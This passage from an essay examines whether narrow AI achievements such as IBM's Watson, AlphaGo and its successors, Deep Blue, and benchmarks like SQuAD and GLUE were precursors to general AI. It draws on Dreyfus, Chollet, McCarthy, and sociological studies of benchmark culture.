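To pursue this goal, scientists who had mostly worked alone, each trying to beat the last published result, moved into one room with no cubicles. A few couldn't adjust and left. Ferrucci assumed that no single algorithm would be enough, so researchers built competing ones separately and then combined them. In *Weighing Watson's Impact*, published in Communications of the ACM, he said the breakthrough was this integration rather than any one part, and that progress would have been slower if all the developers had needed to agree.

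In the same article, Lillian Lee, a language researcher at Cornell University, said nobody could fairly dismiss Watson as brute force, as some observers had dismissed the chess computer Deep Blue. Watson used machine learning to decide how confident to be in an answer.

However, a team pursuing a public goal has reason to use anything that helps to reach it, including things of no wider use. Watson's speed on the buzzer helped it in the quiz but didn't improve its question answering. It could press the buzzer within 10 milliseconds when it was confident, and it beat both champions to the buzzer on 24 of 30 clues in one round.

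The show's changing style put a more useful kind of pressure on the team, because it forced them to make Watson more flexible. When one of the scientists sorted the test clues by date, the team found that Watson did worse on those written after 2002, when the show had made its clues more playful.

#### A set of challenge problems

At a workshop in February 2008, researchers from IBM and several universities discussed the danger of tuning a system to one test. The best systems could answer 70% of TREC's factual questions, but their performance tended to drop sharply when the organizers introduced a new subject or type of question. Ferrucci and colleagues took this as a sign that teams might be adjusting their systems to each year's contest, and that progress had been incremental rather than general.

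Their solution was a set of "challenge problems". A good one is impossible to solve without a significant improvement on some measure, such as speed, accuracy or question difficulty. They scored five candidates from 0 to 10 on eight measures. They acknowledged that the scores were subjective, but the scores show what each problem was for.

| Challenge | Task | What it demands most | What it demands least |
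|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Answer 500 simple questions from about a million news articles within a week | Accuracy, range of subjects | Speed, interaction |
| TAC | Answer 500 questions, including ones about people's opinions, from blog posts | Coping with informal, ungrammatical text | Speed, interaction |
| *Jeopardy!* | Beat champion players | Confidence estimates, speed, range of subjects | Reasoning beyond stated facts |
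| Learning by Reading | Answer hard questions about one textbook and explain the answers | Inference, explanation | Range of subjects |
| Sustained Investigation | Help an analyst through a long series of questions for a report | Interaction | Confidence estimates |

They then hypothesized that a solution to one of these problems might be of little practical use alone, but that researchers working together on a balanced set would produce a general question-answering ability that people could adapt to new business problems at a predictable cost. They expected methods developed for one problem to carry over to others. For example, if a *Jeopardy!* system became good at judging its own answers, researchers should apply its method to the other problems. They also wanted researchers to share their code, and pointed to RoboCup, a robot soccer competition that requires teams to publish theirs.

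This argument is more careful than "Watson won, so general AI is closer". Watson's win could not have confirmed the hypothesis, because it concerns a whole set of problems and *Jeopardy!* is only one of them. Even the full set would not have measured adaptability, which was not among the eight measures. Ferrucci and colleagues noticed this and proposed further challenges, which they considered necessary, to give a system limited time to adapt to new sources or a new subject. DeepQA's trial on TREC questions was roughly such a test, and the system did well, but people did most of the adapting.

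The hypothesis was also about general question answering, which is narrower than general learning. After the match, Ferrucci, who led the project, told Communications of the ACM that extending Watson's approach beyond one domain would require a feedback loop in which the system learned from context, from its users and from its own failures. So he thought learning was much of what the approach still lacked.

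The argument from hard goals is mainly a good reason to expect an ambitious project to produce useful methods that others could reuse. It can't be used to predict whether later builders will want them.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaProof

The best precedent for a program that excels at one task leading to something general is AlphaGo, which Google's AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, by four games to one. Go has about 250 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts around 150 turns, so no computer can examine every line of play.

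*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains how the program got around this. DeepMind first trained a neural network on about 30 million moves by strong human players, until it could suggest likely moves. This network won only 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program, but 85% after it improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind then used 30 million games of self-play to train a second network to estimate the chance of winning from any position. During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead from the current board, using the networks to decide which moves to consider and how good the resulting positions were.

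Each of the later systems removed something that people had supplied, or added a new ability.

**AlphaGo Zero (2017)** removed the human games. It started from random play and learned Go entirely by playing itself.

**AlphaZero (2017)** removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero could turn one training position into eight. Chess has no such symmetry, so Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped this step in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They also allowed for draws and used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They gave AlphaZero no knowledge of how to play each game beyond its rules.

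It learned by alternating between search and training. For each position, the network gave a probability for every move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A look-ahead search then produced better move probabilities, π. When the game ended with the result *z*, training moved *p* closer to π and reduced the forecasting error (*z* − *v*)². For a forecast of 0.5, the error was (−1 − 0.5)² = 2.25 if the player lost and (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 if the player won. The improved network made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

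AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a leading shogi program, after less than two. These times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the training games. In 100-game matches, the fully trained AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

**MuZero (2019)** planned without using the rules of the game, which AlphaZero needed to work out what would happen after each move it considered. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues added a network that learned to predict what mattered for planning, namely the reward, the best next move and the likely result, without having to reconstruct the board or the screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. It also learned 57 Atari video games and beat the previous best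 system on 42 of them. Looking ahead helped much less in the Atari games than in Go, perhaps because the learned predictions were less accurate for Atari.

**AlphaProof (2024)** extended AlphaZero's learning method from games to mathematics. Google DeepMind (2024) combined the method with a pretrained language model and had the system write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This partly reversed AlphaGo Zero's move away from human data, because a pretrained language model learns from what people have written. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers used Lean partly because it is difficult to verify the reasoning of language models that work in ordinary language. They automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into formal language for training, according to another Nature Asia summary.

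AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. They scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

#### How far the precedent goes

AlphaGo and its successors are very good evidence that a method developed for one task can be reused for others. The same company, with many of the same researchers, extended a method from one game to three, then to 60, and then to mathematical proof.

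AlphaZero is much poorer evidence for transfer. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of it for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero's design a remarkable general learning method but adds that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. A person who is good at shogi would probably pick up chess faster than a beginner, but each copy of AlphaZero started from nothing. AlphaZero therefore falls short of general learning, although it needed far less human help with a new game than earlier programs had.

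No one could have predicted all this from AlphaGo's 2016 win alone. Deep Blue had also beaten a world champion, but Silver and colleagues point out that chess programs of its type need a lot of human work before they can take on other problems. AlphaGo's method was a better guide to its future than the win, because much of its skill already came from training.

Go is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning. As Dean notes, its rules are exact and every game ends in a win or a loss, so a program can play itself millions of times and get a correct result each time. Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind, made a similar point to Fast Company (2026), saying that games capture something important in real life and that people can practice them many times. Proofs written in Lean have the same advantage, because Lean can check whether AlphaProof's proofs are right. MuZero could plan without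 the rules, but it still had to practice in the real games, and its main Atari results took 20 billion frames of play.

A quiz has no equivalent, because an answer key covers only questions that someone has already written. If two copies of Watson had quizzed each other, neither could have learned the date of a battle that was missing from their library. IBM also could not make more training clues by letting Watson play. The AlphaGo precedent therefore applies best to questions whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics, and worst to the factual questions that made Watson famous.

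People also disagree about how much later work builds on AlphaGo. In his tenth-anniversary essay, *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. He also credits AlphaGo with opening the way to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and compares AlphaGo with AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer code. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, doubts that either AlphaFold or AlphaEvolve came from AlphaGo's ideas. The two accounts are partly compatible, because AlphaGo's success may well have persuaded DeepMind to attempt protein folding even if AlphaFold didn't reuse AlphaGo's ideas.

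Hassabis admits that DeepMind's scientific systems are "highly specialized". His example of a general system is Gemini, Google's family of language models, which also handle images, sound and video. An advanced version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad using an approach that Hassabis says was inspired by AlphaGo. He also says the latest models use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but doesn't specify which ones or how much they contribute. If he is right, a general model has reused techniques from a narrow one, but its range of abilities comes largely from pretraining on text and other data, which AlphaGo did not have.

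Another difference is that DeepMind made AlphaGo more general by removing human games, Go-specific tricks and finally the rules, and letting training replace them, whereas IBM's engineers adapted Watson mostly by adding things such as new sources and scorers. They could not have removed the scorers, because the part of Watson that learned to rank answers had no other evidence to learn from.

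## The view that they are isolated achievements

AlphaGo's successors show that a narrow program can lead to more general ones, but many narrow successes have not. Skeptics think that success on quiz shows and reading tests belongs in the second group. Their oldest argument comes from work on machine translation half a century before Watson.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1950s, researchers made quick progress on machine translation, and many came to feel that a working system was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, called this an illusion because the many problems they had solved were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

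The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) quoted that passage in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* and found the same pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" across AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, a program he had helped write lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. In 1960 the developer of a program that proved simple geometry theorems predicted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not doing so by then.

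Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as one continuum, with the programs of his time at the low end and people further along. In his view, computers could manage rote association, such as word-by-word translation, and simple formal problems, such as tic-tac-toe, and could do a little in complex formal systems like chess. But he considered informal activity, including ordinary language and riddles, completely beyond digital computers, so success in the easier areas gave no reason to expect success there.

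Dreyfus later adopted Bar-Hillel's name for the mistake, the first-step fallacy. Calling a program a first step assumes that there is a path and that the program is on it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Climbing brings the monkey closer to the moon but can't get it there.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, uses the same comparison and gives three modern examples. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and others described GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence.

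Watson fits the pattern well. Its accuracy rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Adding more scorers would have improved its quiz play, but there is little reason to think it would have produced a program that could learn an unrelated task such as bookkeeping.

GPT-3 turned out differently. OpenAI and its competitors kept pretraining larger language models in broadly the same way and added more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By 2026 they had general models that could write software, do mathematics and answer quiz questions without anyone rebuilding them for each task. People who called GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence were right, or at least much closer to right than the monkey comparison suggests.

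An argument that commits the first-step fallacy can still have a true conclusion. Pointing out the fallacy shows that success alone doesn't prove there is a path to general learning, but it doesn't show that there is no path. Settling that question requires other evidence. In 2020 there was some evidence of a path for GPT-3, though there had never been any for Watson, because the same unchanged GPT-3 model could already do many different tasks.

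Dreyfus made a similar mistake in the opposite direction. He took the stagnation of the early 1960s as a sign that computers were near their limit, but stagnation is about as weak a guide to the future as rapid early progress. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and language models now handle ordinary language on digital computers. Bar-Hillel was also too pessimistic about some methods. He devoted a section of his survey to criticizing the "overestimation of statistics" in translation research, but statistical learning from huge amounts of text eventually made machine translation good.

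Dreyfus was closer to the truth in thinking that hand-written rules could never capture language. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who thought such problems might need a new type of computer whose "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". The adjustable numbers in a neural network fit that description, although the network runs on an ordinary digital computer.

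Dreyfus also pointed out that people eventually turned lead into gold, but only after they gave up alchemy and learned about the atomic nucleus. By this comparison, language models succeeded because their builders changed methods, and Watson was like alchemy. The comparison is too harsh on the part of Watson that learned from data, but reasonable for the scorers that engineers wrote one by one.

### Who acquired the skill

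A person who plays chess well had to learn how, and the ability they used to learn it would have worked for many other things. So we take a person's skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, and we're usually right. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this inference fails for machines, because a machine may have gotten its skill in some other way.

An engineer can work out how to solve a type of IQ test question and write the solution as a program. The program will do well on the test, but Chollet writes that "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". He therefore does not consider the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, unfair.

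Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given three things:

- **Priors** are what the system knows before it starts, including whatever its designers built in.
- **Experience** is the practice or data that it gets.
- **Generalization difficulty** is, roughly, how far the situations in the test differ from those it has practised on.

By Chollet's definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks that nobody prepared them for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. For example, two programs might each answer 70% of a set of medical questions correctly. Engineers spent two years writing rules about diseases for the first, while the second learned from a textbook and 200 practice questions. They are equally skilled, but the second is much more intelligent by this definition because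 it acquired far more of its skill itself.

A program that learns a skill from data may still be unable to learn other tasks, because developers can produce skill at one task by supplying enough data, just as they can by building in knowledge. Chollet describes a program that only stores situations, each with a suitable action. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the same action. With unlimited examples from any one video game, such a program could master that game and still be unable to play another.

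Chollet cites OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet argues mainly from games, but his definition is easy to apply to Watson. Watson had enormous priors, since engineers had chosen its library and written its scorers. It also had a lot of experience from old clues. The clues in the match were new, but they resembled thousands that Watson had been trained on and its designers had seen, so answering them took only what Chollet calls local generalization. Broad generalization would mean coping with situations the designers could not have foreseen. The category with joined postal abbreviations,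 which Watson did not have to face, would have come closer to testing that.

Watson acquired some skill itself by learning how much weight to give each kind of evidence. But people usually supplied the new kinds of skill it needed, as they did for WatsonPaths.

This argument is convincing about Watson itself, but less so about what researchers can learn from building such a system. Chollet claims that developing systems which rely on ever more data for a single task teaches researchers nothing about achieving generality, and writes that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not, as far as he knew, found any application outside board games. But DeepMind applied the method to Atari games the same year Chollet wrote this, and later to mathematical proof, even though the systems' skill at board games did not transfer.

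GPT-3 has also weakened Chollet's point about data. He thought that the neural networks of 2019 could generalize only locally, though he allowed that later methods might do better. A year later, GPT-3 could do some new tasks after seeing a few worked examples. It had needed a vast amount of training text, but OpenAI had not trained it separately for each task.

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) applies much the same argument to recent language models. Roitblat lists 17 things that people contribute, from the training data and the number of layers in the network to the wording of the question, and says that the machine only adjusts its own parameters.

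That understates the importance of the adjusting, through which the model acquires its knowledge of everything from grammar to geology. Even if the list is right, a language model differs from Watson. People make most of the 17 contributions once, and the resulting model can do many tasks, whereas engineers had to make new contributions to Watson for every new kind of question.

Roitblat also thought that the models of early 2025 could repeat published solutions to puzzles that need a flash of insight, but could not solve one that had no known answer. Within months, however, a version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which are new each year and so have no solutions on the web to repeat. By late 2026, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that no person had solved.

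### The wrong architecture

Goertzel thought Watson was much closer to a search engine than to a robot overlord, and he objected to its design. In his view, human intelligence comes from many abilities working together, and Watson had at most part of one of them. A second version might make fewer silly mistakes, but he did not expect it to move from quiz shows to Nobel Prize-winning work.

A 2011 post on a New Atlantis blog made a similar case by going through Watson's mistakes. One clue asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. Watson answered "leg", but the correct answer was that Eyser was missing a leg. It answered "Picasso" when asked for the art period that a Paris museum covers. For one clue in the category "Name the Decade", none of its top three answers was a decade.

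The post's writer concluded that Watson was a search engine with some basic language processing added, and that it did badly when a clue lacked distinctive keywords or required it to combine facts. In the writer's view, IBM's biggest accomplishment was the idea of putting a computer on *Jeopardy!*.

A reader replied that there is an enormous gap between finding a page that contains the answer and producing the answer. IBM's experience with Watson supports this. Watson's searches usually returned the right answer among hundreds of candidates, and most of the work was in choosing one and deciding when not to answer. Older systems such as PIQUANT could also search, but they did badly on the same kind of clues.

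It is unfair to call IBM's Watson a "search engine", but Goertzel's main point still holds. Better ranking of possible answers would not have enabled Watson to learn a procedure or come up with a new idea, because no part of it was designed to do either.

Chess was an earlier narrow success that did not spread as people had expected. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) recall that researchers once argued that serious progress in chess would produce many insights, and techniques useful for real-world problems, but they conclude ("well, no") that it did not.

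They wanted a measure that would not reward being good at one thing, and started from one that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed:

Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the system can expect to earn in an environment, and *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that fully describes it. Every extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more.

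Suppose there were only three games, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and a top score of 1 in each. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A program similar to Watson would play the most complex game perfectly, fail at the others and score 0.125. A program that got half marks in all three would score 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125), or about 0.44.

Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because there is no general way to find the shortest program. Schaul and colleagues therefore proposed testing a system on a large sample of games, with a limited time for each. The system could spend part of that time learning, and only its later play would count. Watson could not have taken such a test, because it could not learn a new game by itself.

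But the same paper contains a counterexample to its verdict on chess. Schaul and colleagues say that Arthur Samuel's early checkers program introduced what was arguably the first reinforcement learning algorithm, and that it started a major strand of modern AI research. Developers still use reinforcement learning to train general models. Deep Blue played chess much better than Samuel's program played checkers, but Samuel's program had more influence because it could learn, using a method that did not depend on the rules of checkers.

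A design can therefore be wrong for general intelligence as a whole and still contain something that later systems need, as Goertzel expected of Watson.

#### Whether Watson understood anything

In 2011, two critics argued that Watson understood nothing. The philosopher John Searle wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that it had not understood the clues, its own answers or the fact that it had won, because a computer only manipulates symbols according to a program. The linguist Noam Chomsky said he was no more impressed by Watson than by a bigger steamroller.

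Critics who say Watson understood nothing may be right, but this has little bearing on whether it was useful to later work. Searle's argument applies to any computer program, including one that could learn every job a person can do. Someone who accepted the argument would have to say that such a program also understood nothing, but could still ask which earlier programs had helped people build it.

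### What the tests measure

Some of the most cited language tests of the 2010s had ambitious names, such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) and General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE). By 2021 the best systems had passed the measured human scores on both, and one headline said that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

Mitchell thinks the names encouraged such conclusions. The tests covered only very limited versions of the abilities they were named after, and many allowed shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that lead to the right answer without the skill the test is supposed to require.

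Jia and Liang had already found good evidence of this by adding misleading sentences to SQuAD paragraphs. Each sentence resembled the question but did not answer it, so the systems it misled had apparently learned to look for similar wording more than to work out what the paragraph meant.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no fixed set of questions can have construct validity as a test of a general ability. They compare such tests to a museum, from a *Sesame Street* book, that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through the Tall Hall and the Carrot Room before reaching a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

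The contents of GLUE were nearly as haphazard. Its designers asked colleagues for ideas, got 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing, format complexity and whether systems still had room to improve. The eight or nine remaining tasks each involved a single sentence or a pair of sentences. The designers did not start from a theory of which skills make up language understanding, so a high score could not show that a system had them all.

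Companies were less careful. In January 2021, after one of its models beat the human score on SuperGLUE, Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE was a harder successor to GLUE, and four of its eight tasks were question answering.

Roitblat argues that it is a logical fallacy to infer general intelligence from a passed test. A system with general intelligence would pass, but so would a method that works only on that test. The logic is correct, but a result can be good evidence without being proof. The harder it would be for a narrow system to get the same result, the stronger the evidence is.

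Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a system is general, and that a general system would pass a test 90% of the time. If narrow systems pass it 80% of the time, a pass should raise your estimate only to about 11%. If narrow systems pass just 5% of the time, a pass should raise it to about 67%.

SQuAD was a test of the first kind, since developers could train a narrow system on tens of thousands of similar questions. But the value of a score also depends on the system being tested. GPT-3's score on the TriviaQA quiz was more informative than a similar score from a specially trained program, because OpenAI had not fine-tuned GPT-3 for quizzes and it could also do many other things. The main doubt about such scores is that the model may have memorized the answers.

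These criticisms were aimed at systems that are now obsolete. General models do well on the reading tests of that period without special training, and researchers have moved on to harder tests, including some that check reliability by repeating or rewording a question. The basic objection still applies to the new tests, because they too are finite. But Microsoft's announcement looks less foolish than it did, because general models came within a few years, even though SuperGLUE was poor evidence that general AI was coming.

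Tests that measure general ability badly can still help people build it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning could not have taken off as it did without ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that they criticize as severely as GLUE. They also call the success of BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google, a breakthrough, and say that researchers first showed effectively how well it worked by testing it on GLUE.

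A popular test can also misdirect research, and chess is their example. In the 1960s, AI researchers concentrated on searching ever deeper through possible moves, which won games, and neglected other problems and approaches.

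## How historians and sociologists explain which achievements count as milestones

Supporters and skeptics of question-answering milestones both assume that whether a result led to later advances is a fact about the result. Some historians and sociologists ask instead who calls a result a milestone and what they gain by it. In their view, "precursor" and "curiosity" are partly labels that people attach afterward, and a label can change even when nobody has learned anything new about the result. Labels also affect later work, because researchers and funders choose projects partly by what they think counts as progress. Chess is the best-studied case.

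### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time for correspondence chess. He called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, referring to the fruit fly that geneticists breed in their laboratories. Kronrod later lost the directorship of his institute after physicists complained that he was wasting computer time.

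John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", compared chess in AI research to fruit flies in genetics. McCarthy (1989) wrote in *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* that elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but that a geneticist can keep 1,000 flies in a bottle and breed a new generation in two weeks. Geneticists study flies without wanting better ones, and researchers could likewise use chess to study thinking even if nobody needed a better chess player.

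McCarthy thought that chess programmers had mostly given up on this kind of science. In a book review that appeared a month after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, compared computer chess to a genetics in which researchers had bred flies for racing since 1910. They would have learned something, but mainly they would have "very fast fruit flies". He listed three habits of human players that he thought programs would need for harder problems:

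- People consider only the promising moves. Programs did this too until about 1969, when programmers found that examining every move worked better, because the programs had sometimes thrown out good ones.
- People notice that a move is bad for the same reason as a similar move in another position. An early Soviet program could do this, but later programs rejected the same bad moves millions of times.
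- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and study each one. On a board four times as wide, McCarthy thought, people would play almost as well as usual, while programs could no longer search deeply.

McCarthy wanted chess tournaments with severe limits on computing, such as one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers could win only by having better ideas. In the 1970s he also told a manager at DARPA, the US defense research agency, that a student's chess program had helped with recognizing complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student's dissertation not mention DARPA's support.

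#### Why one method won

In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) explains how programmers came to drop those habits. In 1950 Claude Shannon proposed that a chess program could either examine the possible moves to a fixed depth or follow only the most promising lines, as people do. Shannon preferred the selective approach and expected the exhaustive one to play slowly and badly, but he worked out only the exhaustive one in detail.

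The chess program's core procedure is called minimax. The program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It scores each final position, for instance by counting 1 point for a pawn and 9 for a queen, then works backward, assuming that both players choose what is best for them. Suppose White has two moves, and Black's replies lead to scores of +3 or −2 for White after the first and +1 or 0 after the second. Black would pick the lower score each time, so the first move is worth −2 and the second is worth 0, and White should choose the second.

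Minimax was robust and easy to program, and one version from 1976 fit into 1,024 bytes of memory. Minimax programs also played better as computers got faster, even without new ideas, so chess researchers could show steady progress when most of AI could not. After a minimax program won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

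Ensmenger argues that researchers chose chess as much for cultural reasons as for its exact rules, which checkers and Go also have. Chess players already had a written notation, a large record of past games, numerical ratings and a network of tournaments. Many early programmers played chess, and the public regarded skill at it as a sign of general intelligence. Matches between American and Soviet programs could also serve as small Cold War contests. A $100,000 prize, offered from 1980 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion, rewarded only winning.

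The result, in Ensmenger's words, was that "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared."

This explains very well why minimax took over computer chess. Ensmenger's larger claim, that minimax came to dominate AI research as a whole and overshadowed other problems, is harder to accept. LUNAR and the other language programs of the 1970s did not draw on minimax, and the commercial AI boom that followed centered on programs with hand-written rules for tasks such as medical diagnosis.

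### Deep Blue and the AI effect

Deep Blue was the high point of this approach. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match that *Newsweek* put on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Kasparov resigned the last game after 19 moves. Deep Blue ran on 480 custom chips and could evaluate 200 million positions per second. IBM then took the machine apart and never explained its workings to other researchers' satisfaction.

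In 1950, Shannon wrote that a machine that played good chess would force us either to admit that machines might think or to narrow our idea of thinking. Many people narrowed it, a response known as the AI effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He had now realized that a player could bypass deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping one's wings. Ensmenger presents this as a response to Kasparov's defeat, but the newspaper article he cites is from February 1996, when Kasparov had just won an earlier match, so Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess before the defeat.

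The computer scientist Drew McDermott used almost the same comparison for the opposite purpose in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). In his view, anyone who denies that Deep Blue thinks about chess might as well deny that airplanes fly, since their wings don't flap.

McDermott was answering critics who said that Deep Blue only searched blindly. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it out of unintelligent steps, as the brain presumably does with neurons. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. We call this insight because the player isn't aware of making the comparisons, but we would call it mechanical in a computer because we could watch the computer make them.

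Yet McDermott also thought Deep Blue was not intelligent, or at most "a little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

McDermott's two points help separate good reasons for demoting a milestone from bad ones. If people demote chess because they can see how the program works, they will have to demote everything a machine ever does, since somebody can always inspect the steps. Narrowness is a better reason because it counts against Deep Blue and Watson but not against a model that answers quiz questions, writes software and proves theorems.

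### How shared tests reorganized the field

Most AI researchers never took part in a televised match, but from the late 1980s more and more of them competed on shared tests. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that this competition changed the whole field. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, read archives, and tracked publications on different methods among 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

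In their account, DARPA spent the 1960s and 1970s giving large grants with few conditions to a small circle of researchers. Those researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and had no way to settle it, so they attracted support by talking up their success on toy problems. By the late 1980s the funding had run out.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager at DARPA, proposed that speech recognition teams compete to transcribe recordings their programs had not processed before. The team that got the most words right would win the grant, but every team would have to share its methods.

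His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, with two entrants scored by a crude count of correct words. One program, from Carnegie Mellon, relied on hand-written rules, and the other, from the company BBN Technologies, on statistics. Linguists had dismissed the statistical method as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams invited, it beat the rule-based program decisively, which settled a dispute that years of argument had not resolved.

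The model spread to the Text Retrieval Conference, which DARPA and NIST started in 1992 (Orr and Kang, 2024, *AI as a Sport*). So the question-answering contests IBM entered before Watson grew out of the same reform.

Koch and Peterson think the reform worked because it let researchers make progress without agreeing on a theory of intelligence. It also encouraged caution, since the safest way to set a record was to improve the leading method slightly. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet photograph-recognition contest by a wide margin. Publications on neural networks began rising rapidly the next year, while those on rival methods stayed flat even though the field was growing fast. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows only one crop.

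They think the field lost work on other virtues, such as methods that people can explain or that need little data and electricity. One of their examples, the "learning curve", bears directly on general learning. Papers used to include this graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so programs that learned quickly got credit for it. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced it. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and the learning curve came much closer to measuring that than the tables do.

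Koch and Peterson concede, however, that the monoculture is perhaps moving AI closer to its original dream of general intelligence. They attribute this to researchers concentrating on commercial tasks rather than being free to explore. Events since 2024 have made this large concession look even more important, because a field that organized itself around narrow tests did produce general models.

The publication counts show that neural networks took over but not why. One explanation is leaderboard pressure, which some of the interviews support. A scientist at Apple called adding data and computing power "the path of least resistance", because it guaranteed some improvement. Another explanation, which Koch and Peterson also give, is that neural networks could use graphics chips and huge data sets and rival methods could not. In that case the tests mostly revealed which method was better. Both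 explanations are probably partly right, and *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper on the same history, combines them. Benchmarks favored large neural networks, and because these networks are so hard to understand, researchers had to rely even more on benchmarks to judge them.

#### Research as a sport

Orr and Kang study how researchers came to accept scores as the measure of progress. They start in the early 1960s, when Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits. They put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and Highleyman later offered copies to anyone who paid for reproduction and postage. Researchers badly needed shared data. One method for reading handwriting had scored 78.4% in its inventors' own test but only 19.6% on these characters. Highleyman warned that the set was incomplete and should serve only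 as a temporary standard, but other laboratories used it to rank their methods.

Their most striking case is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs, offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its predictions of customers' film ratings by 10%. More than 50,000 people took part, and near the end some kept refreshing the leaderboard. The system that won in 2009 combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. By then the company was also streaming films, and it learned more from what people watched than from the stars they awarded.

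Orr and Kang picked their cases to illustrate an argument, so we can't use them to estimate how often a winning score turns out to be useless. People may also have reused ideas from the winning system even though Netflix decided not to use all of it. Still, the Netflix Prize is a clear example of a celebrated result that didn't do the job its sponsor wanted.

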